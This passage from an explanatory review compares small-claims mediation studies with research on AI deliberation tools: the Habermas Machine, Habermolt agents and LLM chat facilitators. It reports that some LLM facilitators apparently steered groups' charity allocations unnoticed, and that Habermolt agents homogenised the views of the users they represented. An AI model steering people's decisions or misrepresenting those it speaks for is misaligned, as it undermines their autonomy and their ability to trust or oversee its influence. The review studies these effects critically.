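Differences in settlement rates don't explain the ranking either. People who settled were far more likely to be satisfied with the outcome of mediation than those who didn't, but Anglo women settled in 75 per cent of their mediated cases, compared with 60 per cent overall.

### Allowing for the type of case

Some of the gap reflects who brings which claims. The legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished repeat players, who go to court often, from one-shot players, who may go once in their lives. Repeat players include debt collectors with lawyers, while a woman suing a neighbour over a fence is usually a one-shot player. In Albuquerque, minorities were more often one-shot players than Anglo men were.

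LaFree and Rack therefore compared the groups again after controlling for nine features of each case, including its size and type, any counterclaim, and whether each side had a lawyer. In court, the shortfall for minority male claimants shrank from 0.197 to 0.080, and no ethnic or gender difference remained significant. In mediation, the same group's shortfall shrank from 0.381 to 0.197 but was still significant. The shortfall for minority women in mediation fell from 0.310 to 0.148 and was narrowly no longer significant.

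The controls suggest that judges treated similar cases similarly, but they don't change how much people received. A claimant who loses money because she can't afford a lawyer may not find the explanation reassuring. Courts also favored claimants with lawyers. Having a lawyer raised a claimant's ratio by 0.28 in court and by only 0.04 in mediation, so LaFree and Rack rejected the idea that informality gives repeat players a larger advantage.

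What remained of the ethnic gap depended on who the mediators were.

| Mediators | Anglo claimants | Minority claimants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Anglo | 0.715 | 0.374 | 0.341 |
| One Anglo, one minority | 0.759 | 0.406 | 0.353 |
| Two minority | 0.607 | 0.495 | 0.112 |

Hermann and colleagues concluded that the disparity disappeared with two minority mediators. These averages, which do not control for case type, still differ by 0.112. The difference is not statistically significant, but the last row covers only 43 cases, 16 of them with minority claimants, and a real gap could easily go undetected in a group that small. The gap also narrowed partly because Anglo claimants received less.

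The most extreme result involved minority women claimants whose mediators were both women. In the six such cases that ended in a monetary outcome, the claimants received an average of 6 cents per dollar claimed, compared with 67 cents in other cases with two female mediators. Six cases are too few to support a general claim about female mediators. All ten cases with this combination in the full sample ended in agreement, nine during the session and one immediately afterwards, so the mediators would have scored perfectly on settlement rate.

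### Cases without a dollar figure

LaFree and Rack could calculate these ratios only when the parties settled on a sum. They excluded almost half of the mediated cases (126 of 280) because the parties either failed to agree or settled largely for something other than money, such as a repair or the return of property. They excluded only 11 of the 323 court cases on these grounds.

The mediation averages therefore cover only people who agreed to settle. A claimant who accepts $300 on a $1,000 claim lowers the mediation average, but if she refuses and goes to court, she drops out of that average and may raise the court's. Some of the difference between the two forums could come from this sorting. That would not make the difference harmless, since accepting low offers is one way a weaker party could lose out in informal bargaining.

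Excluding non-monetary settlements affects minority claimants more, because they reached such settlements in 26.1 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent for Anglo claimants. Suppose three people each claim $1,000. One settles for $500, another for $300, and the third gets her car repaired, which is worth $900 to her. The average ratio of value received to amount claimed is 0.40 without the repair and 0.57 with it. The gap in value received may therefore be smaller than the gap in money.

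Minority claimants were significantly more satisfied when their settlement included something substantial other than money, while for Anglo claimants the difference was not significant. Some of the minority claimants' satisfaction may therefore come from cases that the money averages omit, which makes it harder to compare satisfaction with the amounts received.

### Why might people who received less be more satisfied?

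Minority claimants may have valued other things more than money. LaFree and Rack thought these claimants generally defined their goals in less strictly monetary terms, and Rack later argued in a book on the same data that Latinos and Anglos pursue monetary justice in different ways. If so, the claimants' ratings may be a better measure of what they gained than the ratio is.

But goals alone would not explain why the gap changed with the mediators' ethnicity. Unless the mediation centre matched mediators to cases, claimants who met two Anglo mediators should have had much the same goals as those who met two minority mediators. LaFree and Rack concluded that Anglo mediators were more likely to treat an Anglo's monetary claim as fixed and a minority claimant's as open to negotiation. Minority claimants also dropped their claims in 16.7 per cent of cases, compared with 5.7 per cent for Anglo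 claimants.

One of their examples shows how hard a single rating can be to interpret. A Hispanic woman who owned a jewellery business sued an Anglo businessman over a silver belt buckle he had damaged, and they reached a non-monetary settlement. She told the interviewer "I was not happy with it" and that she had not felt comfortable confronting him, yet she rated herself "very satisfied" with the outcome. A satisfaction score alone records that rating and omits her other comments. Perhaps she valued avoiding a confrontation more than the cost of the buckle, or perhaps she gave a polite answer.

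Respectful treatment is a plausible explanation because of the fair process effect. *Process Matters* (Howe and Fiala, 2008) studied survey answers from 281 New Mexico cases randomly assigned to mediation in 1990 and 1991, apparently from the same project. Parties were more satisfied when the mediator seemed neutral and in control and let them give their views, when they felt they had some power, and when the discussion was less hostile. Ethnicity and gender did not affect satisfaction, which seems to contradict the MetroCourt ranking. Both findings could hold if minority claimants more often felt heard, because the ethnic difference might then vanish once Howe and Fiala accounted for that feeling. These findings are only associations, and a person who liked the result may remember the mediator as more neutral.

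Low expectations could produce the same ranking. To test this, researchers would need to know what each claimant expected before the session. The interviewers asked what the parties thought the respondent "really" owed, and *Small Claims Court & Mediation*, a chapter of Rack's book, traces how positions moved from the original claim to the final sum. But a claimant may believe she is owed far more than she expects to get. LaFree and Rack (1995) made the data public in *Metro Court Project*, so others could at least check whether satisfaction depended on how far a settlement fell below what the claimant thought she was owed.

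Minority claimants may also have had weaker claims. Respondents admitted less liability to them at the outset, which fits this explanation, but LaFree and Rack took it as a sign that respondents were less willing to accept minority claimants' claims as legitimate. The court results offer some support for their view. If the claims had been weaker in ways the controls missed, judges should also have awarded minority claimants less, but the difference in awards was not significant after the controls. This comparison is limited because different people went to court, and minority claimants in mediation were more often one-shot players than those before a judge.

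A Hispanic man sued his Anglo neighbours for vandalism. He had witnesses, and the neighbours had already confessed to most of the damage, so in this case, at least, a weak claim was not the problem. The two Anglo mediators described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the neighbours clarify what they wanted.

Gunning (2022), in *Justice for All in Mediation*, cites the Albuquerque results as evidence that people of colour do worse in mediation, and reports that Rack later found an "Anglo-protective bias" among the mediators. Gunning also reports that minority men paid more as respondents, but that difference fell from 0.143 to 0.069 with the controls and was no longer significant, so the evidence for bias comes mainly from the results for claimants.

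### Evidence from other courts

Studies elsewhere have found parts of the same pattern. In Washington, DC, Fix and Harter's *Hard Cases, Vulnerable People* (1992) reported that women, minorities and people with lower incomes were more likely to be satisfied with mediation. It also examined costs, settlement and compliance, but not how much each group received, so it supports only the satisfaction half of the Albuquerque finding. *Role of Ethnic and Gender Differences in Mediated Conflicts* (1995), which analyzed 27,852 community cases in New York State, linked ethnicity and gender to the outcome of mediation. Ethnicity and gender were also linked to the type of dispute and the degree of violence, so the differences in outcome are hard to interpret.

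Two earlier small-claims studies, summarised by Resolution Systems Institute, bear more directly on whether ratings are related to the money people receive or pay. In Maine, Craig McEwen and Richard Maiman found that 67 per cent of people in mediation thought the settlement fair, against 59 per cent of those whose cases went to judgment. The share of the claim that was paid was less closely related to perceived fairness in mediation than in court. In Ontario, Neil Vidmar found that satisfaction with the outcome rose with the share of the disputed amount that the plaintiff won and with the belief that the hearing was fair. Ratings in these courts seem to have partly reflected the money, but less so where the parties had mediated.

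Bernard (2008), in *Minorities, Mediation, and Method*, disputes the emphasis on ethnicity. She reviewed 125 small-claims cases involving minorities, using reports that law students in Oklahoma wrote over four years about the sessions they mediated. She concluded that gender may matter more than ethnicity and that social class may matter more than either. She also argues that Delgado's safeguards help only people who can pay for them, and that most small-claims courts do not apply the rules of evidence anyway. Craver (2017), in *Do Alternative Dispute Resolution Procedures Disadvantage Women and Minorities?*, also doubts that courts are clearly better for these groups, since stereotypes can influence judges and jurors too.

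Bernard does not claim statistical validity, and her evidence comes from mediators, who would be unlikely to report favouring one party if they did so unknowingly. In Albuquerque, LaFree and Rack added income, education and employment to their analysis and found no significant effect on the ratios, although all three were related to the kinds of cases people brought. Class may therefore have mattered there mostly through who had a lawyer and who was collecting a debt. Bernard proposes keeping a judge available, so that a case returns to court as soon as the parties or the mediator believe mediation can no longer produce a fair result. That would protect a claimant who felt badly treated, but a satisfied claimant who had accepted 40 cents on the dollar would have no reason to ask for the judge.

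## The Habermas Machine: preferred by participants, but was it fairer?

In Albuquerque, researchers could compare people's satisfaction with the money they received. A group statement about the voting age has no dollar value, so its evaluators need a different benchmark. The Google DeepMind team that developed the Habermas Machine tried two, asking outsiders to judge the statements and estimating how much weight minority views had in the text. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*.

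The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom the developers credit with the idea that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. They collected their data in 2023 and built the system on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. The scores are therefore dated, and a system built on a current model might do much better. The question of how far endorsement can show that a statement is fair applies to newer systems too.

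### From private opinions to a group statement

Participants, usually in groups of five, never talk to one another. They see the same question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each has five minutes to write an opinion in private. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. A second, much smaller model then predicts how each participant would rank the statements, based on the opinion that person wrote.

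The second model gives every candidate statement a score for every person. If two candidates' scores for someone differ by d, the predicted chance that that person prefers the higher one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when they differ by one. The system uses the scores to rank the candidates for each participant, then counts the rankings as equally weighted ballots using the Schulze method, an election rule that compares candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats each of the others head to head wins, and near-copies of a statement do not split its vote.

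This simulated election takes place before anyone sees a statement. In the main experiments, the system ran it several times to produce several statements, which participants then rated and ranked. A real election under the same rule picked a winner. Each participant privately wrote a critique of the winning statement, and the system used the critiques to draft revised versions. Participants rated and ranked these too, then chose between the original winner and the revised winner. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

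The developers trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality. They trained the second on earlier participants' rankings of statements by how much they agreed with them. The stated aim was to maximise endorsement, which was also a main measure of success, so the usual risks of using a rating as a target apply. The researchers recruited new participants and held some topics out of training, so the test was not circular. A good result shows that the system learned to write statements people endorse, but any claim about fairness needs other evidence.

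### A narrow win over human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred their work. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The odds of a higher rating were also greater for the machine's statements, by a factor of 1.36 for endorsement and 1.54 for quality.

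Part of the machine's six-point margin over an even split could come from length. Its statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and length affected both rankings and ratings. The machine kept its advantage in endorsement after the researchers controlled for length, but they don't report the same check for the rankings behind the 56 per cent figure.

Participants' own effort is another possible explanation for the good ratings. In the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of final choices. Each had written a critique by then, and people tend to value things they have worked for. To test this explanation, the researchers had 245 new participants write critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the statements that followed. Participants ranked the statements written with the critiques higher, even after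 the researchers controlled for length.

That experiment provides much of the test needed in light of the voice research, because it separates the effect of being asked from the effect of having the answers used. The participants had all made the same effort, so the difference in rankings came from the text. They could also compare a written statement with their own opinions, unlike the students in the 1990 workload experiment.

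An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), offers similar evidence. The researchers based some group statements on only some members' opinions, without telling the group. The members they left out were more likely to dissent. This counts in favour of endorsement as a measure of fairness, because it shows that endorsement responds to exclusion. But this is only a tendency, and some people whose opinions the system never read may still have agreed with the result.

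### What the outside judges saw

A separate group of 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the statements by the machine and the human mediators.

| What the judges rated | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear and informative | Machine better |
| Illogical | Machine less so |
| Captures the majority's perspective | Machine better |
| Reflects the writer's own opinion | Machine less so |
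| Summarises the opinions fairly | No significant difference |
| Includes the minority view | No significant difference |
| Polarising | No significant difference |

So the judges did not favour the machine on the two questions closest to fairness. Yet in the article's one-page summary, Tessler and colleagues write that external judges rated its statements higher for "perceived fairness". This does not match the detailed results, in which the judges' ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions.

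The summary may refer to the question about the writer's own opinion. The abstract calls the machine's statements more "unbiased", and in a later paper the developers say people perceived them as more impartial. A mediator who keeps her own opinions out of a statement is impartial in one sense, but she can still leave out the views of half the group. A good score on that question therefore cannot replace a good score on the question about whether the summary was fair.

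Only one of the four favourable results would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The judges rated nine qualities, so the correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. The result for clarity and informativeness has a p-value of 0.001, but the other three range from 0.022 to 0.037. However, 155 raters may have been too few to detect a modest difference in fairness.

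The human mediators also had no critique round. The judges were comparing first drafts, so their ratings don't show whether revision made the machine's statements fairer to minorities. The evidence on that question comes from the text of the statements.

### Measuring the minority's share of a text

The researchers used a language model that converts any passage into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they embedded two reference sentences, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes" and its opposite. They then gave every opinion and group statement a position score, from opposition to support, based on where it fell along the line between the two.

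They then looked for the mixture of the majority's and minority's scores that best reproduced the group statement's score. Suppose the majority's opinions all score +1 and the minority's all score −1. A statement that gives the minority a weight of w scores (1 − w) − w, or 1 − 2w. A weight of 0.29 gives a score of 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 gives 0.28. Both scores are on the majority's side of the midpoint, 0, which the statement would reach if the minority had a weight of 0.5.

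Tessler and colleagues found that the first statements gave minorities an average weight of 0.29, in line with their average share of group members, 29 per cent. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03. The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority. They take this as evidence that the system avoids a tyranny of the majority.

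This is better evidence about fairness than an endorsement score, because participants' feelings affect it only through the opinions they wrote. It also lets us answer a question that the outside judges could not. But the two weights cannot both be ideal by the same standard. If fairness means influence in proportion to numbers, the first drafts were right and the revisions gave minorities too much influence. If it means extra protection for people who would otherwise lose, the weight of 0.36 is an improvement, though the measure doesn't show how much protection is enough.

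The measure is also crude. Position scores had a correlation of 0.64 with participants' own ratings of where they stood, so they captured about 41 per cent of the variation in those ratings. More importantly, the scale measures only how far a text supports or opposes a proposal. Two people might both oppose lowering the voting age to 16, one because she thinks teenagers are too inexperienced and the other because schools do not yet teach enough about politics. A statement that adopts the first reason and ignores the second could still get exactly the position score the second person would want.

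A vague statement can score well too. "There are good arguments on both sides, and the matter needs further study" would probably land near the middle of the line, although it grants neither side anything. An average weight can also hide large differences between groups. If minorities got twice the proper weight in half the groups and none in the other half, the average would still look proportional.

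*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) says the measure is also imperfect because common ground often reframes the issue in a way that a mixture of the original opinions cannot represent. For example, a group divided over compulsory voting might agree that the government should make voting easier. That could be a good compromise, but its place on a line between compulsory and voluntary voting would not show why.

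### Opinions moved towards the majority

The process also changed what people thought. The researchers measured agreement within a group as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first main experiment, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side went from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In another experiment, participants read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not change.

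The movement favoured majorities. Among groups that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The imbalance is larger than it looks, because the minority would grow more often if everyone were equally likely to switch. In a group split four to one, for example, four people could join the minority and only one could join the majority.

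People may have moved towards the majority because it had better arguments, or because a statement written in the group's name made them feel outnumbered. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, and found no significant relationship. In surveys described in the 2026 paper, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Both results are evidence against crude pressure, though people do not always notice when they are conforming.

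Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly were also more influenced by the other members' starting positions. The researchers suggest that a good statement helped people change their minds. But people who had already moved towards the group may equally have found its statement easier to endorse. In that case, a high rating partly measures how far the person moved and cannot show that the statement was fair to their original view.

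A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, recruited to match the UK population, produced similar results. Endorsement was about as high as before, and agreement within groups rose again. Across groups, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused such shifts.

### Four sevens and a one

Suppose five people rate two statements from 1 to 7. Statement A gets 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, while statement B gets 5 from everyone. Which statement wins depends on the rule used to choose between them.

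| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.8 | 5.0 | A |
| Votes, head to head | 4 | 1 | A |
| Product of points above 1 | 0 | 1,024 | B |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 5 | B |

The third rule is Nash's if a rating of 1 means that the statement is no better than having none. The last is often called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, because it considers only the person who does worst. A developer who reported average endorsement would call A the better statement. A would also win the Habermas Machine's election, and the fifth person's objection would not change the result.

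A is not obviously unfair. Four people get a statement they fully support, and choosing B would lower each of their ratings by two points to spare one person. The lowest-rating rule also gives great power to anyone willing to exaggerate. The fifth person might quite like A but rate it 1 to get B. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues defend rankings partly for this reason, since a ranking does not depend on how strongly people claim to feel. The drawback is that the vote is four to one whether the dissenter finds A slightly worse than B or can't bear it.

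The developers also accept that other rules could be used. A developer could replace the Schulze method with one that gives minorities more say, and in 2022 the team had tried rules ranging from one based on average welfare to one based on the welfare of the most dissenting member. Palomo Hernández writes in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the developers argued both kinds of rule gave similar results, perhaps because statements that please most people seldom leave anyone very unhappy.

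The system may also rarely write a statement like B. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 version had no mechanism for making the candidates diverse beyond avoiding exact duplicates. If all 16 candidates resemble A, a statement like A wins under every voting rule. Equal votes also depend on accurate predictions. If the second model mispredicts the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, their simulated ballots are wrong, and they never see the candidates they would have preferred.

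### The critics and the developers' reply

Palomo Hernández, a political theorist, argues that the developers reduced fairness to satisfying preferences. He describes their approach as utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total or average welfare. That description fits the 2022 version better than the 2024 one, which counts rankings, although the example shows that a vote can choose the same statement as an average. His broader objection is that deliberation should help people work out what they ought to want, whereas the system starts from what they already want. This objection applies to both versions.

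Palomo Hernández also thinks that the developers misread Habermas. For Habermas, people in a discussion must be open to agreement, but the discussion may properly end without it. Palomo Hernández claims that the machine's design rules this out. He is only partly right, because although the system always produces a statement, participants can reject it, and the statement can describe what they disagree about. Endorsement of such a statement is harder to interpret. Five people may all give a 7 to "We disagree about whether prisons deter crime" because it describes them accurately, while agreeing on nothing about prisons.

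Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the process "deliberation without citizens". Participants write and rate, but they never have to answer another person's argument. The critics would rather strengthen parties, trade unions and social movements, which can put pressure on governments. The experiments do not settle this dispute, because the researchers never compared the machine with a live discussion. In the condition without a mediator, people read each other's opinions but could not reply.

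In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra says that the study focused on agreement and endorsement and did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. People can endorse the same statement without doing either. Sætra also suspects that people judge a machine's proposals differently because they see it as neutral, with no motives of its own. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. Researchers could test his suspicion by showing people identical statements labelled "written by a mediator" or "written by an AI system".

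Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that trust in the system may come from misunderstanding its design choices, such as how it ranks statements. A participant who thinks the machine simply reports what the group said may rate it as fairer than one who knows the developers trained it to win endorsement.

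In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues concede some of this. They agree that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and say nobody yet knows whether a group needs these to accept a proposal and carry it out. They recommend showing participants the system's predictions of their preferences so they can correct mistakes. They also describe the statements as proposals for further discussion rather than binding decisions, which lowers the stakes of an unfair draft. They warn that in large groups, maximising endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

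The Habermas Machine's developers now treat their 2024 results as a start on the question of fairness. They split fairness into three parts: whether the candidate statements cover the range of views, whether the system predicts everyone's preferences equally accurately, and whether the voting rule is fair. Participants' ratings of the final statement don't distinguish between these. A person who gives it a low rating may dislike it because no candidate represented her, because the system misjudged her preferences, or because she lost a fair vote.

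### What later systems changed

Some newer designs bring back conversation. *Beyond Moderation* describes a system called Dynamic Deliberation, in which people discuss an issue in rounds and vote on AI-written consensus statements between rounds. The AI also suggests what to discuss next. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and the effects were strongest among those who began with the most extreme views. This partly answers the complaint that discussion was missing, although the evidence of success is again participants' preference.

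Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, aim instead for the statement that best suits the least satisfied person. Their system searches for it by building text a word or word fragment at a time. To estimate each person's satisfaction, they prompt a language model with that person's opinion and measure the statement's perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. A perplexity of 3 means that, on average, predicting the next piece of text is as uncertain as choosing among three equally likely options.

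For the person whom each statement suited least, their best method had an average perplexity of 2.87, compared with 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine's statements (lower is better). This comparison favors the new method, which searched for text with low perplexity and was then scored on perplexity. A different language model had also written the original statements, which could have raised their perplexity regardless of content. A prompted version of the Habermas procedure scored 9.67, better than the original. The test covered only three scenarios and collected no human ratings of the new statements. When Blair and Larson compared a similar measure with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, they found a positive but rather low correlation.

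They also propose choosing among statements by lottery, with probabilities that maximise the product of everyone's expected gains. In the five-person example, if gains are measured as rating points above 1 and the lottery picks A with probability p, each of the four supporters expects 4 + 2p points and the dissenter expects 4 − 4p. The product is largest when p is 0.4, so the group would get A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. No subgroup could do better for itself by using its proportional share of the probability. Few groups would want to choose their common position by lottery, but the calculation shows how much influence a lone dissenter could have under a rule that is neither a majority vote nor a veto.

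*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents replace people in most of the process. An agent interviews each user, keeps notes on their views and then takes part in discussions for them, often while they are away. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank those statements. The Schulze method then picks the winner from the rankings, which are the agents' predictions of what their users would endorse.

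Low and colleagues found signs that the agents were losing individual views. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Near-identical opinions are easy to reconcile, so high agreement among agents could be a sign that the system represents people badly.

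They also compared ten ways of producing a group statement and concluded that statements which represent everyone tend to be less useful to a policymaker. The evidence for this trade-off is mixed, because it comes from two AI judges that disagreed. Each judge compared a baseline statement with one from a prompt that asked for a specific proposal, and chose the one that better represented each user's views. One judge chose the specific proposal in 26 per cent of clear comparisons, and the other chose it in 87 per cent.

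Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email invites them to check. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have read their agent's work and been content with it, while others may never have opened the email. The site's revision records don't show which users did which.

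## AI discussion facilitators: people felt included, but participation was no more equal

An AI facilitator joins a live group chat, asks questions and sums up while the members work out a compromise themselves, whereas users of the Habermas Machine never talk to one another. The chat leaves a transcript, so researchers can compare how included people felt with how much each of them said. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in two experiments at Google DeepMind, reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often praised it for including everyone, but they did not share the talking more equally than without one.

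### Three people, three charities, five minutes

The researchers ran the experiments in November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The first experiment had 204 participants in 68 groups of three, and the second had 675 in 225. Each group held three discussions, each about a different set of three charities from a total of nine. Members privately divided a budget among the three charities, chatted by text for up to five minutes under animal names, and then privately divided the budget again.

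Participants earned $15 an hour whatever they decided, but their answers helped determine how the researchers split a real $7,200 among the charities. The more closely a group's final answers matched, the more those answers counted, so members had a reason to give way on details.

The first experiment compared three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), each given the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. These were fast models from 2025, and newer ones may facilitate better. The second experiment used only Gemini. Each group had one discussion without a facilitator, one with a summarising facilitator and one with a principles-based facilitator, in random order. The summarising facilitator restated members' views and pointed out common ground, but was instructed not to suggest allocations. The principles-based facilitator watched for six problems,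 such as hasty agreement, and had a remedy for each. For example, if participation was uneven, it was meant to invite quieter members to speak.

### Preferring a facilitator without feeling more heard

In the second experiment, participants were significantly more likely to prefer a facilitated discussion. According to the paper's abstract, inclusivity was their main reason, but this is true only if responses about the two facilitators are combined. People who preferred the summarising facilitator mentioned its structure more often than its inclusivity (141 mentions against 90), and those who preferred the principles-based one mentioned its questions more often (134 against 106). Many people preferred no facilitator, mostly because their group already agreed.

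| Average in the second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard and understood (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfied with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Messages from members per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in messages within a group | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Rise in agreement score (0–100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |

The first row complicates the claim that facilitators made people feel included. Participants rated how heard they felt right after each discussion, and these ratings were no higher with a facilitator. The praise for inclusivity came from comments about which discussion they preferred. Ratings of 4.5 out of 5 leave little room to rise. The average may also have hidden a split, with people who liked the facilitator feeling more heard with it and others feeling less heard. The researchers could check this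 by comparing each person's rating of their preferred discussion with their ratings of the other two.

The first experiment had a similar mismatch. Participants liked Haiku least, yet they felt slightly more heard with it (4.3, against 4.1 with each of the other two models). Haiku wrote about 226 words per discussion while the others wrote more than 500, and participants sent more messages when it facilitated. In the Gemini discussions, the facilitator wrote 82 per cent of the words. Participants may have preferred facilitators that visibly did more work, even though those facilitators left them less room to talk.

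### How equal was the talking?

Parisi and colleagues measured inequality as the variance in the number of messages that the three members sent, which is zero when they all send the same number. If they send 7, 5 and 3 messages, the average is 5, the squared differences from it are 4, 0 and 4, and the variance is the average of those, 2.67. If they send 6, 5 and 4 messages instead, the variance falls to 0.67.

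The average without a facilitator was 2.22, closer to the first of these groups than the second. With facilitators it was 2.39 and 2.14, and with standard errors of about 0.2, neither differs detectably from that. The result is especially disappointing for the principles-based facilitator, which diagnosed uneven participation 277 times and nearly always chose to invite quieter members to contribute. But it sent far fewer messages than it made diagnoses, so some of those invitations probably never reached the group.

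Variance is a poor fit for measuring equality here because it also depends on how much people talk. Members who send 14, 10 and 6 messages have the same shares of the discussion as those who send 7, 5 and 3, but four times the variance. Facilitated groups sent about 14 messages rather than 15. If the shares had stayed the same, that difference would have lowered the variance from 2.22 to about 1.93. Both facilitated figures are higher than 1.93, so there is no sign that the shares became more equal, even after allowing for the shorter discussions.

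Counting messages also treats "ok" like a carefully argued paragraph, and it can't show whose suggestion the group adopted.

### Moving the money without changing the agreement score

The agreement score uses Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when people give identical answers and about 0 when their answers are no closer than chance. The researchers converted it to a scale from 0 to 100 by multiplying it by 75 and adding 25, and they set negative results to zero. Facilitators did not significantly improve this score, but they had little opportunity to, since the median score after discussions without a facilitator was already 100.

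Members get a perfect score whenever they all choose the same split, whatever it is. Three people who all choose 40/30/30 score 100, and so do three who all choose 34/33/33, although the first charity gets six percentage points less under the second split. A facilitator could therefore change where the money goes without affecting the score.

Parisi and colleagues call this "algorithmic steering". The Global Fund for Women's average allocation was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one.

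The researchers randomised the order of the conditions, so this is reasonable evidence that the facilitators caused the shift. The analysis was exploratory, and nine charities and two facilitators gave 18 comparisons in which a large difference could appear by chance. The p-values were below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after correcting for 18 tests, but the largest of the 18 differences is probably somewhat exaggerated. The evidence that Gemini raised allocations to an animal welfare charity in the first experiment is weaker, because that experiment had no unfacilitated discussions and the comparison relies on groups from the second.

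The researchers' explanation is based on transcripts. Facilitators often repeated the splits that members proposed, including unusual ones, which may have made those splits seem more legitimate. In one Gemini discussion, a member had given 20 per cent to a charity for orphans and another had given it nothing. The first then offered to accept zero. The facilitator proposed a 50/50/0 split, asked members by name to confirm it, and all three agreed. But it had also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans, so it is hard to say whether it steered the group or just restated a split the group was already moving towards. An experiment could test the explanation by forbidding some facilitators to repeat numbers.

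According to the abstract, participants also reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions. But the published questionnaire has no question about trust in the process, and the ratings that can be compared across conditions were no higher with a facilitator. At most, the results show that trust and steering occurred together, not that steering increased trust or that trusting participants were easier to steer. Testing either possibility would require measuring trust directly and checking whether it was higher in the groups whose allocations moved most.

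### Better decisions that participants did not notice

The charity task left a facilitator little to improve, because everyone had the same information and most groups agreed anyway. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task, asking 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. The facilitator summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and argued against early agreement, without knowing which candidate was best.

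The share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate rose from 32.6 per cent without a facilitator to 56.5 per cent with one. Inequality in the number of words members wrote was similar in all conditions, and so were participants' ratings of how well the group had worked together. The ratings were therefore consistent with behaviour in the discussion, but an evaluator who relied on them would have concluded that the facilitator made no difference, even though the groups' decisions had improved greatly.

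On seven of eight questions, participants rated a facilitator that addressed the whole group higher than one that messaged each member privately. But with either version, 26 of 46 groups reached the right answer.

### Equal feelings are not equal participation

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind project that shares two authors with the charity paper, used participants' ratings to measure equality. It compared facilitators following expert instructions with one that had learned its own rulebook from earlier conversations. With the learned rulebook, average reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. Members of the same group also gave more similar ratings for friction, comfort and feeling heard, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a more equitable experience.

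Members of a group can give similar ratings without participating equally. If one member writes 80 per cent of the messages and all three rate their comfort at 5, the ratings have no spread. The spread also tends to shrink when the average moves towards the end of the scale, as it did for friction. The researchers also did not assign the facilitators at random. They compared 154 new groups with 144 earlier ones, and the new participants began with lower expectations of AI. The lower friction may still be a real improvement, but it is not evidence that quieter members had more say.

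### When writing more felt worse

The members of all these groups had equal status. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 96 Korean participants in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The junior's background information favoured a riskier option than the seniors' did, and the researchers said that the junior's pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Each group made one decision without AI and one with one of two AI systems. The first system posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. The second also let the junior send it private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own so that the seniors would not know who disagreed.

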